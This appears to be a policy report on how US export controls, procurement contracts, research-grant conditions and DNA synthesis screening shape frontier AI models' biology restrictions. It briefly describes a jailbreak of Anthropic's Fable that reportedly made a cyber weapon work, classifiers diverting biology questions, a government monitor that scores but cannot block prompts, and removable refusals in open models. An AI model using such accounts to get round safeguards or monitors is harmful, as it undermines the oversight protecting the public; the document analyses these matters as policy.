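A White House official told Axios that the framework required by the June order was finished by its early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies but did not plan to publish it.

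According to leaked terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cited several people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Officials from several offices would take part in the 30-day review. For that review, the framework calls for limits on employees' access to the model, high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Axios does not specify whether the limits apply to the developer's employees, the government's or both. The framework excludes open models and, by its own terms, does not restrict them after release.

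CBS News reported on September 10, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on October 13. The questions he said outsiders could not settle included which models it covers and whether companies may still share those models with foreign governments.

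### A laboratory with one foreign researcher

A university laboratory in Boston studies antibiotic resistance. Its director is a US citizen, and one of its postdoctoral researchers is from Canada and on a temporary visa. On June 11 both could use Fable, but they mostly used it for statistics and code because its launch classifier sent almost every biology question to Opus 4.8.

The letter of June 12 left the director free to use Fable but required a licence for the postdoc. It made no exception for any country, even a close ally like Canada. The restriction would not have applied to the postdoc if she had held a green card. The subject of her research made no difference. Anthropic couldn't tell the two scientists apart, so both lost access that evening.

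If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the laboratory would have had to screen some users itself. For example, if it had a script that sent data to Fable for cleaning, the postdoc could have used the model by running the script, without an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that deemed exports may include such indirect use through internal tools and automated agents. The laboratory would have needed a second version of the script just for the postdoc, and many laboratories would have found it easier to stop using Fable.

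The exclusion for fundamental research would have covered the results the postdoc produced with her colleagues, but not a controlled model that Anthropic supplied for the work.

The June 26 letter exempted foreign employees, so the postdoc could have used Mythos if her university had been on the approved list. A visiting student on a foreign scholarship might not have counted as an employee. The list was mainly for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, so a microbiology laboratory was unlikely to be on it. Once Commerce withdrew the controls, the postdoc could use Fable on the same terms as the director.

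The laboratory therefore lost Fable as a coding and data-analysis tool for less than three weeks, while Opus 4.8 kept answering its biology questions. The order was a nuisance but took away very little biological help. A laboratory that had just built its software around Fable would have suffered more.

The limits on GPT-5.6 withheld more biology capability. OpenAI reported that Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on long genomics analyses while using fewer tokens, and the model had its own safeguards against biological misuse. Although OpenAI linked the limits to the executive order on cybersecurity, laboratories outside the small preview group could not use the improved genomics skills until OpenAI widened access. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that this government-approved group was also the only one that could get versions with relaxed safeguards, so a biologist whom OpenAI would have trusted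 with such a version still needed to belong to an approved organisation.

This kind of spillover is hard to avoid with general-purpose models, because the same product can find software flaws and analyse a genome, and an export licence covers the whole product. The June controls also affected Mythos for longer, whose biology users were still all at US organisations in September.

### Whether the review covers biology

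The executive order covers only cybersecurity. It defines a covered frontier model by its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at designing viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the resulting framework as a way to test cybersecurity abilities and risks.

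The leaked definition is broader than the order's. "National security risks" could easily include help with biological weapons, which the government has treated as a national security matter for decades. But the Axios account does not mention biology, and the people who described the framework said it does not define the phrase. Officials could read the phrase narrowly, to match the order, or use it to review a biology model without rewriting it. The public evidence does not show which reading they have adopted.

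Formally limiting the review to cybersecurity may make little practical difference for the largest models. Any new flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is likely to be strong enough at hacking to qualify. During the 30 days that officials have the model, they can also test its biology capabilities, especially if the Commerce centre that already does such tests takes part. The limit would then affect only which models the government reviews.

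The definition matters more for specialised models. A closed model built for life-science research might have worrying biological capabilities but no unusual hacking ability, so whether it needs review depends entirely on how the undefined phrase is interpreted. An open biological model such as Evo 2 is outside the framework under the leaked terms, whatever it can do. Excluding open models would be strange in a review aimed at biological weapons, because they are the hardest to control after release. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to protect open development from a cybersecurity review.

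### The legal objections

Commerce relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But it found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, including people from countries that section 744.22 doesn't cover, such as Canada.

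The harder legal question is whether an Anthropic customer receives any technology. A person who uses Fable sees its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology does not count as a release if the technology is not revealed. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

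Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the risk of distillation would more easily justify limits on mass querying by suspicious accounts than a ban on one researcher asking for help with statistics.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use the exclusion for published software, because so many people had access to Fable. This is one of the weaker arguments against the order. The main objection to the order is that using Fable does not transfer the software, and if so, it is hard to argue that Anthropic published the software by letting people use it.

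In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that lawmakers doubt existing law gives Commerce this power. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

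Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later but left its reading of the law in place. BIS could use the same reading in another letter, including one about biology.

### The government's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

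If that sequence is right, the speed of the order is easier to defend. Writing a public rule takes months, and a dangerous model could do great harm in that time. Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was. It did not mention a request to withdraw the model in its June 12 statement, and the House members asked Commerce whether the department had made one.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He acknowledged that the letter had not gone through an interagency review but said the law did not require one.

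The centre's view of Fable doesn't obviously support the order. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The centre may still have thought the remaining risk too high, but neither it nor Commerce has published an assessment showing this. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This makes it harder to explain the order by those abilities alone, particularly since the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting.

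When a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's process. His answer is unusually direct evidence that officials expected the threat of export controls to encourage cooperation with a voluntary review.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to doing so without published standards, disclosure or a clear route to court. An administration could then favour one company's release over a competitor's, or choose trusted partners for political reasons, and outsiders would struggle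 to find out.

People with very different politics have made similar complaints. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the government would hide both its criteria and the reasons for its decisions. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies knew rules that smaller ones had to guess.

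The government could keep its test questions secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them, and still publish how it defines a covered model, how long the review takes and how to appeal. A company with a new biology model needs that information to decide whether to ask for a review.

Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology classifier in August, less than six weeks after the export controls ended. Because this loosened many of the model's biology limits, the June export order probably did not frighten the company into keeping them all in place. Anthropic kept its block on professional research, so it may still have been cautious about the most sensitive work. Fear of another order could in theory make developers keep their biology restrictions tighter than they otherwise would, since a single narrow jailbreak was enough to take Fable off the market and a broad classifier lowers the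 chance of another jailbreak.

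## Government purchasing

The government can stop a company from selling a model through an export order, and as a customer it can also bargain over what the model will answer. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and sued when the department moved to cut it off. Neither limit concerned biology, but the dispute is the best available test of whether a buyer can make a company drop its restrictions. The court papers also describe the versions of Claude that government staff use.

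### How a contract can change a model

A contract term binds the seller only for that contract. If an agency pays for a chatbot that answers detailed questions about anthrax, the company can still refuse those questions from everyone else. But separate versions cost money to build and test, so the company may give every customer the version it made for the government.

How likely this is depends on which safeguard the buyer wants changed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. The policy is a document, so Anthropic can write a different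 one for each customer. Switching off a classifier for one customer is also fairly cheap, because it runs alongside the model. Changing the training is expensive, because Anthropic then has another model to test and maintain.

Fable's biology limits depend mainly on a classifier, so an agency that wanted fewer limits could get its own exemption. Anthropic would then have little reason to change the limits for the public.

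### Federal rules on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In April 2025 it replaced the Biden administration's AI memos with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it (Department of Energy, 2026). *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December as M-26-04, requires new contracts for language models to include the principles that the model must be truthful and politically neutral.

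M-26-04 is mostly about political bias, but it also lets agencies find out about a model's restrictions. They must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy. If they want more detail, they may ask about the "type of outputs restricted via content moderation and safety filters". A purchasing officer at a health agency could therefore learn, before buying a model, that it blocks virology questions. The memo doesn't require the seller to remove the block.

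An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach of the two principles. A model's refusal to discuss a virus is neither false nor partisan, so it would be hard to call it a breach. An agency might cite the truthfulness principle's instruction to prioritise "scientific inquiry", but that argument would be weak. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

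The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed going much further in its March 2026 draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's "discretionary policies", and the clause would have overridden the seller's terms. The draft would also have barred foreign AI systems from contract work. Two House committee chairs have since proposed a similar ban on Chinese models.

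Neither M-26-04 nor GSA's March draft mentions biology, but the draft could have had a large effect on biology restrictions. No federal law requires a company to run a biology classifier, so a classifier looks like a discretionary policy in the ordinary sense of the words, and a government virologist could have insisted that the seller turn it off. GSA added that sellers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals that came from training could have stayed. Because of that exception, turning off the classifier would probably have affected only the government's version of the model.

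There is a reasonable case for such a term, because a government laboratory has its own safety officers and a public mission, and a software supplier isn't well placed to decide which of the laboratory's lawful experiments should go ahead. The word "lawful" is the weakness, since US law bans the development of biological weapons but leaves much risky research legal. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from an AI policy group, expressed "grave concerns" and warned that a standard of any lawful use only sounds reasonable.

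GSA published a revised clause on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The new version concentrates on protecting government data. It pulls back from the broad licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The revised clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

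The Defense Department acted before GSA. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

### What the Defense Department asked for

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy already allowed some uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations.

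In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The court's order does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop. They may have included a limit on biology, but if so, the two sides did not fight over it.

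Anthropic objected partly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24 but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term.

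Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rule, to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

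Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formalized the supply chain label, and the department's technology chief then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts and two answers

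Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress gave the appeals court in Washington, D.C., exclusive power to review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

Anthropic won in California, where the judge blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. The judge noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator had emailed Amodei that they were "very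 close here" to a deal.

The appeals court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The department may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, explains the majority's reasoning. The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that the test depends on the supplier's actions and that its motive is irrelevant.

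One designation is therefore void and the other stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The factual dispute was about how much control Anthropic keeps after delivery. The department first warned that the company might shut Claude off during a military operation. That fear turned out to be unfounded, since Anthropic cannot alter a model once the department has installed it and cannot see what staff type into it. The department also argued that it will need newer models and that Anthropic decides how to train them, and the appeals court accepted this argument.

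This second argument has some support in biology. A laboratory that switched from Opus to Fable 5 through the programming interface would have had many more virology questions blocked, unless it set up the fallback to Opus. So a new version can take away something a customer depends on. But Anthropic announced that change openly, and the government's case in California depended on the fear that Anthropic would secretly alter a model.

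The majority's reading of the 2018 law could also cover biology safeguards. A company that trains a model to refuse questions about viruses is designing it to withhold a function. If the department demanded a biology model for all lawful uses and the supplier refused, officials could try to use the law again. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the department's demands or risk the same label. In her view, Congress did not write the law for a supplier that is honest about its limits.

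The department's buying power had mixed results. The department did not get Anthropic to remove the two limits, even though the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban took effect. But it could turn to other suppliers. Scientific American reported during the dispute that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for the department's unclassified systems. This suggests that a large buyer can get a less restricted version from companies that want the sale, but it does not show that those companies changed anything for the public.

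### Versions for government scientists

The closest example to a biology case in the court papers involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with officials and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. The order doesn't specify what the prompts were about, but pathogens are a fair guess given the agency's work on disease. Nothing in the order suggests that a contract term forced the change or that Anthropic extended it to other customers.

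Claude Gov has lighter safeguards from the start. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Such a monitor could not divert biology questions as Fable's classifier does, though some refusals that come from training may remain. The court was describing the arrangements in place before the dispute began in February 2026, so newer government versions may differ.

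In August 2025, Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to extend Claude Gov beyond military and intelligence users to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. A government biologist could therefore, in principle, get a version with fewer real-time checks than the one a university biologist could buy. Neither the court's account nor its summary of the GSA agreement specifies which biology questions the government version will answer.

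The Energy Department is the other large scientific user. Its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in American science, could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic announced a partnership with the department that covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. The company said it wanted to give researchers access to Claude and to a team of engineers who would build tools for them. In biology, it suggested early-warning systems for pandemics, detection of biological threats, and faster drug development.

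The announcement does not offer Energy Department scientists looser biology safeguards. This matters because Fable now diverts much of the drug-discovery work that Anthropic had in mind. To get Anthropic's best help, a national laboratory would need Claude Gov, an arrangement like the CDC's, or a place in the company's verification programme for life scientists.

The same announcement mentions that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, had earlier developed a classifier for nuclear risks together. The agency thus helped build a content restriction, with the kind of expertise that NIST's draft guidance called on agencies to share on biology. But the classifier concerned nuclear weapons, and it came from a partnership rather than a condition of purchase.

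Trump's order of February 27 disrupted much of this. The nuclear agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude for its staff, although ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, according to the news site NOTUS. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful of the agency's AI tools, and that "there is no substitute" for reviewing studies, regulatory writing and statistical programming. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the agency.

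The March injunction blocked Trump's order but left agencies free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. For scientists at these agencies, losing Claude altogether would have mattered more than any biology safeguard, since a biology classifier would allow most of the tasks the employee described. Some agencies can also get a specialised model through OpenAI's biodefence programme, which offers GPT-Rosalind to selected government partners.

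### Whether contracts have changed the public's biology rules

There is no documented case of a federal contract term changing a biology rule in a commercial model. The CDC episode comes closest, but it involved a fix for only one customer.

The timing is also evidence against a hidden effect. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" term in January 2026, and GSA proposed its own version in March. If this pressure had carried over to commercial products, Anthropic's biology limits should have loosened, but they became much tighter when Fable launched in June. By the time Anthropic loosened them in August, GSA had backed away from the broad licence.

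The evidence has gaps because the public rarely sees the full terms of an AI contract. A government purchase could also influence the public version of a model without any written record of that influence. For example, a company could loosen a safeguard for an agency, find that nothing goes wrong, and later loosen it for everyone.

Anthropic's resistance over weapons and surveillance is also a poor guide to what it would do over biology. It described those two limits as essential to its founding purpose, but treated Fable's first biology classifier as a stopgap. If an agency made a large contract depend on removing a safeguard like that for its own scientists, Anthropic would probably agree, as it did for the CDC without any such threat.

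## Conditions on research grants and DNA orders

The government can bargain with an AI developer when it buys a model, but when it pays for research it deals mostly with universities, so its conditions usually bind the scientists who use AI models and not the developers. Two White House policies from 2026 rely on such conditions, and neither limits what a model may answer. The July policy bans federal funding for certain dangerous experiments, and the November policy limits where funded laboratories may buy synthetic DNA.

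### How a grant condition works

As a condition of federal grants, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) imposes duties on universities and their scientists, starting before any money arrives. The scientist who will lead the project must decide whether the work meets the policy's definition of dangerous research and attest to the answer in writing. A university official certifies that the application is accurate. If the scientist thinks the work may be dangerous, a university committee with at least five life-science experts helps weigh its risks and benefits.

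The funding agency reviews these attestations and looks for dangerous projects that scientists have missed. It sends borderline proposals to a new government-wide review body, which may also audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. The system still depends on scientists to classify their own work honestly.

A violation can lead to the loss of current grants and a ban of up to five years on new ones, as Executive Order 14292 required. The July policy also requires recipients to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. To win a case under that law, the government must show that a false statement mattered to the payment, and the recipient's confirmation makes that easier to prove. A scientist who knowingly gives a false answer therefore risks a fraud case as well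 as the loss of the grant.

An AI company that took federal money for biology could come under these terms. The policy counts any corporation that does life-science research as a research institution, and the terms go into contracts as well as grants. The company would have to check its own experiments against the policy, but its chatbot would be unaffected.

### What the July policy bans

The policy has a two-part definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

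- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This second part excludes a lot of ordinary biology. For example, getting a mild virus to grow in laboratory mice changes which hosts it can infect, but is unlikely to put many people in hospital.

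The government describes this as a shift from listing agents to judging risk. That approach suits a time when AI can propose organisms that are on no list. But scientists have to sign an answer about whether an experiment "could" have serious consequences, and two careful scientists could disagree about the same experiment.

The policy puts uncertain cases in a category called potential gain-of-function research. An agency may fund such work only after the review body has examined it and recommended that it go ahead. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern among infectious-disease and biosafety experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy allows the development of essential medical products and defences against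 biological weapons, but it could still slow that work if scientists avoid borderline proposals for fear of a five-year ban.

### The clause on computer work

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that would meet the definition, even if the plans result from work done on a computer (*in silico* research). Such plans are therefore covered even if an AI model designed the agent.

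The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. A funded laboratory can therefore train a powerful biological model and design a new virus on a computer without breaking the ban. If the laboratory then proposes to build the virus, the ban or the review may apply.

The exemption applies to the prohibition but apparently not to the paperwork. The policy counts bioinformatics and genomics as life-science research, and institutions with federal funding must evaluate all their life-science research. A computational biologist would therefore still have to attest that a proposal is not dangerous gain-of-function research.

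The policy gives no reason for the exemption. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, and a ban on computational design would have worked against that AI programme. Such a ban would also have been hard to enforce, because a design can be kept on a laptop and doesn't require the staff, materials and space that an experiment does.

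The exemption does not apply when the research involves an "entity of concern". The term covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy required officials to publish a list of these entities within 120 days, by November 17. If an American university built a protein model with a listed institute abroad, it could not use federal life-science money for the project, even if the proteins were harmless. This is the only part of the policy that bans funding for work on a model, and the ban depends on the partner, not on what the model can do. As written, it doesn't cover a scientist from a country of concern who works in the United States, though the deemed-export rule can.

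Under the policy, OSTP will also set up a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The policy assigns the group only monitoring, with no power to stop a project and no deadline for a report, although Nextgov calls it an oversight body. The group may matter when OSTP reviews the whole policy, which it must do at least every four years, because OSTP could narrow the exemption.

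Much of the policy is not yet in force. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed on November 17, 2026, or falls on January 16, 2027. Universities have until January 16 to set up their committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grantees from late July, describes the agency as still working with others on implementation. Trump's 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

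### From the 2024 framework to the November DNA policy

A biologist who needs a gene usually orders it from a company, which builds the DNA from a sequence the customer supplies. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking the customer and the sequence before the company ships the DNA.

Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter using an invented company name bought a small fragment of the smallpox genome, altered to pose as little hazard as possible. The government issued guidance in 2010, but it was also voluntary.

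OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set the first federal funding condition. It carried out an instruction in President Biden's executive order on AI, and OSTP presented it as a way to manage AI's risks. Under the framework, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

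The framework had two stages, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 26, 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. From October 13, 2026, they were to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for harmful sequences that don't come from the listed agents, and watch for short orders that a customer could join together. But nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework. Epstein and his co-authors say it is uncertain how screening will proceed after that order.

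The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came on November 5, 2026. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must verify their customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener, a NIST-verified service that checks the sequence. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The fullest public account of the policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

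NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for finding them, and test the screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

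| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must use approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own attestation | NIST verifies the screener; a public list names approved suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
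| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners |
| Timing | First stage due in April 2025; Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |

NIST will test whether the screening works. Under the old system, funded scientists had little way of knowing whether a supplier's software caught anything. This testing is a more important change than the limit of 50 nucleotides, which the old framework would have reached a year earlier.

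Drew Endy of Stanford University called verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST is late, suppliers can't use a verified screener, and the October 2027 date will be hard to keep.

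The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and "not necessarily" on those who develop AI models or biological design tools. A developer that only sells a model has no duty under the policy, but one that orders DNA with federal research money has the same duty as any other customer.

### An enzyme from model to DNA order

Suppose that in late 2027 a university laboratory with a federal grant plans to use its own AI model to design an enzyme that breaks down polyester, so that old clothes can be made into new fibre.

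The July policy requires the lead scientist to answer the question about dangerous research at the application stage. For a project on a polyester-eating enzyme, the scientist can truthfully answer no because the enzyme is very unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The question takes more thought than it should, though, because the enzyme could fit the policy's definition of a biological agent, which includes components of microorganisms that can cause "deterioration" of "material of any kind".

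No federal limit applies while the laboratory trains the model, generates several thousand designs and picks the best 20, because this work is purely computational. A limit would apply if a listed foreign institute were a partner. If the laboratory used Claude Fable instead of its own model, Anthropic's classifier might pass the request to a weaker model, but that would be the company's rule, not a federal one.

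The DNA policy applies when the laboratory places its order. An enzyme of 300 amino acids needs about 900 nucleotides of DNA, three for each amino acid, which is far above the limit of 50. The laboratory must choose a supplier from the approved list. The supplier verifies the customer and sends the sequence to its screener, which should find nothing worrying in a recycling enzyme. The supplier then makes the DNA and files the record. If the screener flagged the order by mistake, the supplier would have to resolve the concern or report it.

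The laboratory could also print the DNA on a benchtop machine. A new machine would need the screener's authorisation for the job. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the policy leaves out the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but does not require it.

Once the DNA arrives, the laboratory puts it into bacteria that produce the enzyme. NIH's long-standing guidelines on synthetic and recombinant DNA cover this work and call for a biosafety committee at the institution. The July policy also applies, so if the project unexpectedly turned into dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist would have to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

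### The same enzyme with private money

If a start-up with only private funding designed the same enzyme, it wouldn't have to attest to anything under the July policy. The policy only "strongly encourages" such firms to set up similar oversight, but a firm that ignores this may find it harder to get federal money later.

The start-up can also buy its DNA from any supplier, though it may not notice a difference because many large suppliers already screen everyone. But NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The White House wants agencies to apply the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but it included no means of enforcing this.

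An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That share is too large to treat as a small exception, though it doesn't measure how dangerous the research is.

Private laboratories do face some binding laws. The Select Agent Program controls certain dangerous organisms and their genomes, whoever funds the work. In 2004, Congress also made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation. These laws cover only listed materials, so they don't affect the enzyme, and they don't require suppliers to screen orders.

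Some federal rules still apply when a private donor pays for the enzyme project at a university with other federal grants. The July policy requires the university to check all its life-science research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year, including privately funded ones, but it does not ban the private projects. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DNA policy covers every recipient of federal life-science funding, so the university would probably have to use approved suppliers for the donor's project too.

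The White House acknowledges in a footnote to the July policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation. An interagency working group will explore the options for private work.

### The case for checking DNA instead of restricting models

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still see synthesis as the main place to catch misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Screening at that point works the same way whichever model produced the design, so it also covers designs from open models such as GLM-5.2, whose users can remove any refusals.

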